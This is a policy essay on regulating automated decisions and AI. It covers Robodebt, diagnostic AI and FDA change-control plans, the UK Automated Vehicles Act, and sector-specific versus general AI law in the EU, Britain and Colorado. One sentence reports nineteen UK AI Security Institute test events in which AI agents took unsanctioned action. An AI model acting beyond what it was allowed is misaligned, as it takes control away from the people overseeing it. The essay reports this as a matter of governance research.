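The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells officials who draft legislation that a system may make an administrative decision under a statute only with express legislative authority. Requiring agencies to ask Parliament first is worthwhile, but it isn't enough, since SyRI had Parliament's authority too. Permission should also come with conditions that would have mattered to Robodebt's victims. The agency should have to test the method on real cases, and it should not be allowed to collect a disputed debt before a person has examined the evidence. If a tribunal rejects the method, the agency should have to either appeal or stop using it altogether.

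## What does it show for medical devices and self-driving cars?

Makers of medical devices and cars have long had to show that their products are safe, but nobody required the benefit agencies in Michigan and Australia to pass a similar test. In Europe, a company generally has to show this before selling the product. The US reviews riskier medical devices in advance but lets carmakers certify their own cars. These rules exist because errors injure people, including pedestrians who had no say in a car's design, and because buyers can't judge for themselves whether a product such as a pacemaker is safe.

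Approval works best when the regulator can examine a finished product that a doctor or driver will then operate. Software can change after approval, and it can take over decisions the doctor or driver used to make.

### Missed illnesses and false alarms

In diagnosis, a false negative is a missed illness and a false positive is a false alarm. How much each matters depends on where doctors use the software. Suppose two systems are equally accurate. Each catches 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 5% of the others. One looks for cancer in breast screening, the other for heart attacks among emergency patients with chest pain. (The figures are invented.)

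| | Breast screening | Chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Patients checked | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Ill | 60 | 1,000 |
| Ill but missed | 6 | 100 |
| Wrongly flagged | 497 | 450 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 10% | 67% |

A false alarm in cancer screening means more scans and perhaps a biopsy for a woman who felt well. A missed cancer may grow until her next appointment. In the emergency department, a missed heart attack can kill within hours, while a false alarm usually leads to some blood tests and a few hours in bed.

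Emergency doctors therefore have good reason to choose a more sensitive setting. If both systems caught 99% of ill patients but wrongly flagged 20% of the others, the emergency department would get 15 extra false alarms for each extra heart attack it found, while the screening programme would get 276 for each extra cancer.

Too many alarms are dangerous in a hospital as well, because staff start to ignore them. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested a widely used American system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

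### Microsoft's simulated patients

Microsoft AI's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, did far better than physicians in a study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, which the company announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The test used 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a second group of emergency cases closer to everyday practice. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and online references and 22% for those who could not. On the emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

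An earlier paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains how the simulation works. The physician or AI system gets a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with the full record provides only the information requested, and makes up a plausible result if the record doesn't contain one. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the correct one.

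MAI-DxO simulates a panel of doctors. One keeps a list of possible diagnoses, for example, and another looks for evidence against the leading one. In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitiser. An ordinary language model proposed antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis, at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitiser and used tests to confirm that it was the cause, at a cost of $795.

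This is strong evidence that software can work out hard cases from written information, but much weaker evidence about what would happen in a clinic. The physicians worked alone, while in practice generalists refer puzzling patients to specialists. None of the journal's patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the 2025 paper could not use those cases to measure false alarms. An accuracy score also doesn't show which mistakes were dangerous, and the study did not follow anyone's treatment.

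A model can reach a correct final answer through weak reasoning. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test of 21 general models from 2025. All of them got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses. Doctors use that list to decide what to test for, so an illness missing from it may go untested.

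Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them independently, but EconoTimes gives no start date. AI-supported breast screening already has evidence from real patients. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned over 100,000 women to ordinary or AI-supported screening. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and ordinary screening detected 5.0, with nearly the same rate of false alarms.

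### A device that changes after approval

Developers can improve a diagnostic model by retraining it on new data, but the retrained model may make different mistakes. If every update needs a fresh approval, hospitals keep using the worse version for months, whereas if developers can release updates without approval, hospitals will soon be using a model that the regulator never reviewed.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, lets a company get changes to a device approved in advance. Congress confirmed this power in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The company submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can release any update that follows it without submitting a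 new application.

For example, a company might sell software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new scanners if, on a sealed set of test scans, the new version still catches at least 90% of strokes and wrongly flags at most 5% of other patients. A version that catches 93% but wrongly flags 8% would fail. Some hospitals might prefer that version, but the company would have to apply again, so it could not change the balance between missed strokes and false alarms unnoticed.

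A plan only covers changes someone has foreseen, and changes are harder to foresee in systems built on general language models. MAI-DxO can run on models from several companies, and in the 2025 tests its accuracy depended on which model it used. A plan for such a system would need to specify the tests each replacement model has to pass. Software can also perform worse without being changed, for instance when a hospital starts treating older patients, so regulators still need reports from hospitals after approval.

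### Tools for doctors, chatbots for everyone

American law exempts some software that advises health professionals from device rules, as long as the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA's earlier guidance treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. Under its January 2026 guidance, the agency generally won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the professional can check the reasoning. Software that analyses medical images remains a device.

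The exemption relies on doctors feeling free to disagree with the software. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that a doctor who rejects the software's advice is more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who expects this may approve a recommendation she doubts, and her review would then be little check on the software.

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has moved more cautiously. Since June 2025, stricter rules have required manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents. In September 2025 the agency set up a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in healthcare. The older rules it inherited are weak on diagnostic software. They put much of it in the lowest risk class, which lets its makers declare for themselves that they comply.

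None of these decisions required general chatbots to get approval. In both countries, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. AWO found the same limit for assistants sold as "emotional support". When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, and that the new product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

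People may also get less from a chatbot than its test scores suggest. In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues (2026), nearly 1,300 British adults decided what to do in invented medical situations. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used those models did so in about a third of cases, no better than a control group using its usual sources. The models were from 2024, but part of the problem was that users left out important details, and a better model doesn't automatically fix that. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, also thinks human clinicians are still better at telling real patients how urgently they need care.

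Requiring approval for every chatbot that can discuss a headache would be excessive, since people have always looked up their symptoms. But a product's stated purpose is a poor guide to its risk when the company knows that millions of people use it for something else. A reasonable rule would require companies with dedicated health features to test them with ordinary users and report cases of serious harm.

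### Where driving law assumed a driver

In 2018, the British government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend legal reforms, to review the law on self-driving vehicles. They consulted three times and published a joint report with 75 recommendations in January 2022. Their review is a good model for answering the third question of the test, because they took existing rules one at a time and asked what would happen to each if no human was driving.

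Some rules needed little change. A 2018 statute already made insurers compensate victims when a self-driving car causes an accident, and let the insurers recover the money from whoever was at fault. A person in the car can also still arrange insurance or make sure a child wears a seat belt, even when the car is driving itself.

The rules on how people drive were the main problem. Dangerous driving, for example, is an offence committed by a person who drives. If software runs a red light, a court would have to blame either someone who wasn't steering or nobody. It is also unclear who should deal with a breakdown when no one is in the car.

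When an automated system fails, blame can fall on the person supervising it. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The software had failed to identify her correctly, and the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

The commissions considered it unrealistic to expect people to watch the road attentively for hours while software drives. They proposed a firm distinction between systems that help a driver and systems that drive the car themselves. If a car is classed as self-driving, they proposed, the person in the seat should be immune from prosecution for how it drives, and a company should be responsible instead.

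### How the Automated Vehicles Act divides responsibility

Parliament adopted this scheme in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road to intervene if needed. The assessment depends on the place and conditions, so a car might qualify on motorways but not in towns.

**The company**, called the "authorised self-driving entity", must keep the car up to the required standard and have the money and competence to do so. Under the Act, a car breaks traffic law if a human who did the same thing would have committed an offence. The government can vary, suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation after a single infraction. Withholding safety information from the government is a crime.

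**The person in the seat**, or "user-in-charge", is not liable for how the car drives, but must still be fit and qualified to take over. The car may issue a "transition demand", an alert to take control within a set time. She keeps her immunity until that time runs out, and can then be liable like any other driver, unless the offence happens because the car fails to deal safely with her lack of response. She also remains responsible for tolls, and for illegal parking if she chooses to leave the car there.

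If a car needs nobody in the driver's seat, a licensed operator has to detect and respond to problems during the journey. Using a car with neither a driver nor licensed oversight becomes an offence, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment if someone dies.

When a regulated company answers for a fatal crash instead of a guilty driver, the victim's family may lose the trial they would once have seen and get a fine and a software update instead. But the company can correct the fault in every car it is responsible for, whereas convicting one driver does nothing about the next careless one. This trade-off seems worthwhile, provided that the regulator finds out about the faults.

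Most of this scheme is not yet operating. The government can't authorise a vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. A consultation on the draft ran from June to 9 September 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that a motor industry body called for compulsory standards for technicians after MPs debated automated vehicle safety in November. The Department for Transport expects to implement the full Act from the second half of 2027.

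The part on permits for passenger services has applied since 15 May 2026, with minor exceptions. It allows trials of driverless taxis and buses, though taxi-like services also need consent from the local licensing authority. From 7 January 2027, companies may not advertise a car as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has officially recognised it as such.

London's first commercial service began on 3 September 2026, when Uber and Wayve, a British company that develops driving software, started carrying paying passengers under the ordinary rules for private hire cars rather than the new permits. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, notes that a licensed driver must therefore be ready to intervene and stays legally responsible even while the software drives. These drivers are in much the same position as the driver in Arizona.

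### Are self-driving cars safer than people?

The most useful crash figures come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. In a separate study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re examined liability claims over 25.3 million miles. It found two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

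These differences are large, and flaws in the comparison are unlikely to explain all of them. However, Waymo employees carried out the first study and helped with the second. The figures also come from one company, operating mostly in sunny cities it has mapped in detail, so they are weak evidence of how a different system would perform on a wet London street.

They also can't show whether the cars prevent deaths, because fatal crashes are rare. American drivers have about 1.2 fatalities per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate, *r* per mile, would have a chance of about e^(−rn) of driving *n* miles without a death. That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 250 million miles to show that it was safer.

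The British standard is also stricter than the one in these studies. The Act's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", while crash statistics include drunk and reckless drivers. Suppose humans have 100 injury crashes per 100 million miles, and drunk and reckless drivers account for 40 of those crashes and 10 million of those miles. The other drivers have 60 crashes in 90 million miles, or 67 per 100 million. A self-driving car with 80 crashes per 100 million miles would be safer than the average driver but would not meet the British standard.

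A regulator that looked only at crash rates would miss some of the harmful mistakes self-driving cars make. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Texas. Excessive caution also causes problems. *London is the big test for driverless cars* (Wolmar, 2026) describes a test car that got stuck in a one-way street because it couldn't decide whether someone parking was in its way. If an ambulance had been behind it, that false alarm could have led to a death. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) treats interaction with emergency services as a separate criterion for deciding whether to allow these vehicles.

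### Why driving law changed more than medical law

Regulators have mostly adapted medical law to software by changing how they approve and monitor products. They could do this because the law already made the manufacturer responsible for the device and the doctor responsible for the treatment. Carmakers were likewise responsible for their cars, but traffic law made the driver responsible for how the car was driven, including every turn and red light. When nobody is driving, nobody has those duties, however well the car is tested, so Parliament had to make someone else responsible.

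Medicine may eventually need a similar change. A doctor who can be sued for overruling software, and also for following it when it is wrong, is in a position like the safety driver's. If systems like MAI-DxO start treating patients on their own, there will be no doctor to blame. Lawmakers could then adopt the British solution, protecting doctors who properly use an approved system and making the company answer for the system's diagnoses. They would have to do both, because immunity for doctors alone could leave an injured patient with nobody to sue.

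## Should the rules be made sector by sector, or in one law for all AI?

Britain has a statute for self-driving cars but no general AI law. The EU has a general AI law and separate rules for consumer loans and platform work. Both also have data protection laws that apply in almost every sector, so neither relies entirely on one approach. In practice, lawmakers have to decide which duties belong in a general law and which belong in a sector's own rules.

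### Why regulate each sector separately?

A law about AI has to define AI, but people and simple software can do the same harm. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) therefore argues that lawmakers should regulate activities rather than the technology. In 1974 the US Congress banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 it added characteristics such as race and age. The ban applies whether a clerk or a computer scores the applicant. By contrast, lawmakers have little reason to regulate a program that learns someone's sleeping habits to save energy at home, even if it uses AI.

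Sectors also need different technical standards. According to an article in the Network Law Review, explaining a system's output may prevent harm in medicine, where a doctor can question the advice, but may be impossible in a self-driving car that has to act at once. Breast screening and emergency medicine need different balances between missed illnesses and false alarms, so a single accuracy threshold would not suit both.

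In *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, Park (2023) objects that the AI Act gives every high-risk system the same requirements, even though one system may threaten people's safety and another their privacy. Park would group systems by what they do. Systems that allocate opportunities or resources would have to be fair and explainable, systems used for punishment would have to be accurate and explainable, and autonomous machines would have to be safe. These groups cut across sectors, since employers and lenders both allocate opportunities or resources.

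### Why have one law?

According to Park, the European Commission originally justified the AI Act by arguing that AI causes similar problems wherever people use it. Systems can be opaque, complex, autonomous, unpredictable and dependent on data. Lawmakers who dealt with these problems one sector at a time would repeat much of the work, and people in the sectors they had not reached would have to wait for rules.

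A general law can also cover harm that belongs to no particular sector. For example, an app made to produce realistic nude images of identifiable people without their consent may have no sector regulator. A July 2026 amendment to the AI Act bans such systems from 2 December 2026.

A single law could also make people's rights more consistent. Suppose a lender, a landlord and an employer all turn down the same woman. Under sector rules, she may have different rights against each, and perhaps none against the landlord. One law could entitle her to an explanation and a review in all three cases.

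The same rights don't necessarily protect people equally in every sector, though. A review helps a borrower with a mistake in their credit file more than a job applicant when the software gives their whole group lower scores, and it comes too late for someone the police have already arrested.

### Can existing law do the job?

Robodebt and MiDAS both broke existing law, so another prohibition might have changed little. *Struggling to combat the code* (Sinclair, 2025) reports that Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, has recommended AI-specific regulation only as a "last resort". Enforcing existing law also produces evidence of where new rules are needed, because a regulator that brings a strong case and loses has found a gap that lawmakers can then fill precisely.

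In a 2023 policy paper, the British government promised that existing regulators would regulate the outcomes of particular uses of AI. It added, "We will not assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies." Sinclair notes that the present Labour government, like its Conservative predecessor, has rejected calls for AI-specific regulation.

Enforcement of data protection law has been poor, which matters because many sectors have no strong regulator of their own. In 2024/25 the Information Commissioner issued no enforcement notices, nine reprimands and two fines under the GDPR. Germany and Spain each issued more than 200 fines under almost the same legal text, so the wording can't explain the difference. The number of fines is a crude measure because it doesn't show how many people were harmed, but two a year are unlikely to worry many organisations.

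Individuals have not filled the gap by suing. When Sinclair wrote in November 2025, no British claimant had won a case by relying on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. If a department says that an official had a meaningful part in a decision, the claimant has almost no way to disprove it. When the Public Law Project, a legal charity, asked for the criteria the Home Office's software uses to pick out possible sham marriages, two tribunals let the department keep them secret.

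Australian law has had fewer explicit rules on automated decisions than British law, but Sinclair doubts that the extra rules have made British government more responsible. A government can also treat AI-specific rules as a last resort and still regulate automated decisions. Australia's new privacy rule, due on 10 December 2026, covers automated decisions whether or not they involve AI. The framework the government promised after Robodebt could do the same.

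The US federal government also relies on existing law, but it has been weakening some of it. Congress has passed no general AI law, and President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which gave federal agencies tasks in their own fields. Republicans have tried to stop the states from regulating AI, and a Trump executive order challenges state AI laws, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Federal agencies have also removed the effects test from the credit rules and stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases in employment. That leaves Americans more dependent on private lawsuits and on the state laws the administration is challenging.

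### Sorting uses by degree of risk

Lawmakers could also regulate more dangerous uses more heavily, whatever their sector. *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, by Krafft, Zweig and König, proposes two measures of danger, one of which is the harm a bad decision could do, including small harms that add up over many people.

The other is the scope for "agency loss", a term from economics. An agent acts on someone else's behalf, and agency loss is the difference between what the agent does and what that person could legitimately expect. Krafft and colleagues treat the system, together with the organisation behind it, as the agent of the people it makes decisions about, even if they never asked for its services. The scope for agency loss grows if those people can't switch to a competitor or judge the results for themselves, and if the system learns in unpredictable ways or works without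 human checks.

| Class | Situation | Example | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible harm, and customers can judge the result and switch | A service that picks clothes customers can send back | Little or none, since competition is enough |
| 1 | Tiny harms that add up | Adverts in a search engine that favour the company's own products | Disclosure, and tests that compare inputs with outputs |
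| 2 | Significant harm to individuals or groups | Choosing job applicants | Checks on what the system optimises and whether it meets a fairness standard |
| 3 | Severe harm | Detecting breast cancer on scans | Full audits and decisions that inspectors can trace |
| 4 | Intolerable risk | Weapons that kill without human oversight | No use at all |

The framework explains why similar software may need different rules. A shop's fraud filter may annoy a customer, who can go elsewhere, while a benefit office's filter can take away the income of someone who has no alternative. The framework could also cover a crude program like MiDAS, because claimants' lack of choice creates risk however simple the software is.

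Krafft and colleagues deliberately set no exact boundaries between the classes, and they admit that an audit can't settle how much worse it is to detain a harmless person than to release a dangerous one. Their framework also needs a source for people's legitimate expectations. Under lending law, for example, a loan applicant can expect the lender not to discriminate, though not to approve the loan. The classes therefore help to decide how closely to inspect a system, but inspectors need the purposes of the sector's rules to know what to look for.

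### Gaps, duplicated duties and scarce experts

Sector rules can miss similar decisions made just outside the sector. The right to human intervention in consumer credit doesn't cover an ordinary phone contract, and the Platform Work Directive doesn't protect a warehouse employee. A general law that applies only to listed uses also leaves gaps. For example, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance, but not car insurance.

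Combining the two kinds of rule can make organisations do the same work twice. The GDPR and the AI Act each contain a right to an explanation, and according to the Network Law Review article, courts will have to reconcile their scope and the detail they require. The problem is more serious in some sectors than in others. The European Banking Authority compared the AI Act with banking law and found no significant contradictions, but EU lawmakers were worried enough about overlapping rules for machinery to change the law.

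The shortage of experts affects every approach. A small regulator may be unable to hire people who can test a model, but a new AI authority has to find them too, and they may know nothing about a sector such as insurance. Malta has tried sharing experts between regulators. Ellul and colleagues, several of whom worked for Malta's technology regulator, report that other authorities decide when a system needs an audit and the technology regulator provides the framework. The financial regulator required such audits for cryptocurrency businesses, and the health authority required one for the national COVID-19 tracing app. These two cases show only that the arrangement can work, but it seems a sensible use of scarce staff.

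### Do general-purpose models make sectors obsolete?

An employer can use a general-purpose model to rank job applicants, and a benefit office can use the same one to assess claims. The sector still matters because a rejected applicant loses a chance of a job, while a rejected claimant may lose her only income, and the law gives them different rights. The employer and the benefit office also remain subject to their existing rules, but those rules often do not cover the company that supplied the model.

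That gap matters because the developer may be the only one who can fix a faulty model. The Network Law Review article warns that a fault can go unfixed even if every company involved meets its own legal duties.

Separate regulators may also miss a pattern that would be visible in their combined data. In a hypothetical example, a model approves 11% of one group and 9% of another in each of hiring, lending and housing. Each sector's regulator checks the model's decisions on 1,200 people from each group. Using a standard statistical test, each regulator would have only about a 37% chance of detecting the gap. If the three pooled their data, the chance would rise to about 81%. Pooling helps less when each organisation's instructions change the model's bias, which experiments with CVs found can happen.

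Rules for sectors such as credit or hiring can't do much about dangers that arise before anyone decides how a model will be used. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that training can give a model abilities, such as helping to make weapons, that every product built on it inherits. The paper also cites the UK AI Security Institute, which in July 2026 reported nineteen events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action during its tests.

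Agents cross sector boundaries more than models do. One agent might compare loans, buy insurance and book a taxi in a single task. Each step still has its own rules, but a misunderstanding at the start can cause mistakes in all three. The Mills Review asked, for finance, who authorised the agent and who pays for its mistakes. Those questions need much the same answer in other sectors, so a general law is the natural place for it.

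Few countries have rules that apply to the suppliers so far. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules, guidance and strategies relevant to general-purpose AI in nineteen countries and the EU, as of 30 July 2026. They left out the US and China, where developers build most of the leading models. Of the 101 instruments in their data, 25 covered a single sector. The study excluded ordinary credit or employment law that has no specific link to general-purpose AI, so these figures don't show how much of the law on automated decisions is sector-specific.

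Only 22% of the provisions in the study were in binding law, and four in five of the bodies responsible were given their mandates before general-purpose AI existed. Duties fell mostly on organisations that buy or use a system, many of which those bodies already supervised. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally required developers to evaluate their models. So far, then, most of these governments have adapted to general-purpose models by giving existing regulators new guidance.

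### The EU gives some ground to sector law

The European Union's AI Act applies one set of duties for high-risk systems to a list of uses and products. National sector authorities will probably do much of the enforcement. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, changed this arrangement before most of the high-risk duties had started to apply.

**The delay** is the change most people will notice. The start date for high-risk duties moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts and toys. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) says the new timetable should mean that standards are in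 place before the duties begin.

The high-risk duties can take effect much later than these dates. A company that sells a recruitment tool before December 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Until the duties apply, a rejected applicant has to rely mainly on data protection and non-discrimination law.

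The delay fits the argument that standards covering many sectors are hard to write, but sector laws can be delayed too. Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in the same year the EU adopted the AI Act, and most of the British act is not yet in effect either.

Almost none of the AI Act now applies directly to **machinery**. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery law, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers will then find their duties in one familiar law, while the AI Act still sets the level of protection.

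**Other products** stay under the Act, but the Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements where sector law already protects people at least as well. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* mentions medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and requirements qualify, and either Parliament or the Council can block its decision. For example, if medical device law required equally thorough records of a system's operation, a manufacturer might need to keep only one set, but the Act's rule on biased training data would still apply if medical device law had no equivalent.

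This mechanism covers only products, so a bank can't use it for credit scoring and an employer can't use it for hiring. That limit seems sensible, because product safety law already has standards and approval bodies, whereas nobody approves a recruitment tool before an employer uses it. But the Commission might treat two rules as equivalent because their wording is similar, even if inspectors enforce only one of them.

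Other parts of the amendment strengthened the general law. Companies may now process sensitive data to detect and correct bias in any AI system, under strict conditions. A car insurer, for example, can check its AI pricing for ethnic discrimination, though the amendment doesn't require it to. The Commission's AI Office also became the sole supervisor of many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, but lawmakers made exceptions for particular sectors, including regulated products, the courts and some systems provided by police and financial institutions.

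The Act also requires a supplier whose model becomes part of a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's maker the information and technical access it needs, and the amendment added fines for refusing. If someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to help, unless it clearly specified that nobody should make that change. This loophole could leave an employer that adapts a chatbot to screen applicants responsible for a tool it can't properly inspect.

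### Colorado keeps the rights and drops the prevention

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass comprehensive AI rules, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and Elon Musk's company x.AI challenged it in court. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May and passed it eleven days later by large majorities.

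Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless x.AI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lists the seven areas the law covers: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. The EU's AI Act also lists policing, which Colorado's law leaves out, but it doesn't name the renting or selling of homes.

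Colorado's law covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output to help make a decision about someone, if that output materially influences the decision. It excludes some tools, such as calculators, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. If-then software like MiDAS would probably meet this definition but probably not the AI Act's.

Under the rules summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), organisations will have to tell people when they are dealing with an automated decision-making system. If the decision goes against them, the organisation must describe the system's role in plain language within 30 days. They can correct false data and ask for meaningful human review. Developers must provide documentation on the training data and known limitations to organisations that use their systems.

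Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to correct a violation before acting. But people can still sue for discrimination under older laws, and the new law sets out how courts should divide the blame between developer and user. Holland & Knight (2026) adds that a company can't use a contract to make someone else pay for its own discriminatory acts. That should make it harder for software suppliers to shift all the risk to employers.

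The revision removed the general duty to prevent discrimination. According to a summary on Mondaq, it also dropped compulsory risk management programmes and annual impact assessments. These were the parts most likely to reveal bias against a group. Courts and legislators stopped the original law before it applied, so nobody learned whether those duties would have worked or what they would have cost.

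Colorado's insurers still have to test their models under the state's separate insurance law. The new general law exempts some organisations to the extent that they comply with other legal duties. As a result, Colorado's insurance law now requires more prevention from insurers than the general law requires from employers.

### Which duties belong where?

The evidence so far favours splitting duties between a general law and sector rules, according to the kind of duty. A general law suits duties that vary little between sectors, such as telling people that software scored them and letting them correct false data. It is also the best place for rules on suppliers, who may sell the same model to every sector, and for giving regulators access to the data they need to look for bias.

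Rules that depend on how serious an error would be should be made sector by sector. A general right to review can't determine how confident a court should be before it detains someone, whether a benefit office may stop payments before a hearing, or how much an insurer may charge its riskiest customers. Preventing errors requires a general duty to test and sector standards for what counts as a good result.

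Such a division would do little without enforcement, as the British figures show. A government with money for either a new statute or more inspectors should probably hire the inspectors first, unless it has already found a clear gap in the law.

### What evidence would show that one approach protects people better?

To choose between sector rules and a single law, researchers would have to measure the harm itself rather than count laws, fines or complaints. For example, they could measure how many honest claimants lose their benefits, or how much more an ethnic minority pays for the same insurance cover. They would also have to count the people who lose a useful service because a rule makes it too expensive.

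Comparisons within one legal system are more promising than comparisons between countries, which are unlikely to help because countries such as Britain and Germany differ in far more than their AI rules. From December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to AI used to price life and health insurance, but not to AI used to price car insurance. Car insurance pricing will remain mainly under existing insurance and data protection law. Before and after the duties start, researchers could send insurers pairs of test applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent ethnic origin.

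Suppose the price gap within these pairs falls from 8% to 4% in life and health insurance, and from 10% to 9% in car insurance (the figures are invented). The estimated effect of the Act is the difference between the two changes:

(4 − 8) − (9 − 10) = −3 percentage points

The comparison assumes that the one-point fall in car insurance shows what would have happened without the Act. That assumption could be wrong, for instance if a price war broke out among car insurers. The exemption for older systems would also make the Act look weak at first, so researchers should record which insurers still use them.

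From August 2028, researchers could test sector law directly against the AI Act by comparing injuries caused by AI faults in machinery with those in lifts, if lifts remain fully under the Act. Serious accidents are rare, so an answer could take many years. An answer for insurance could come sooner, but only if someone starts collecting prices before December 2027.
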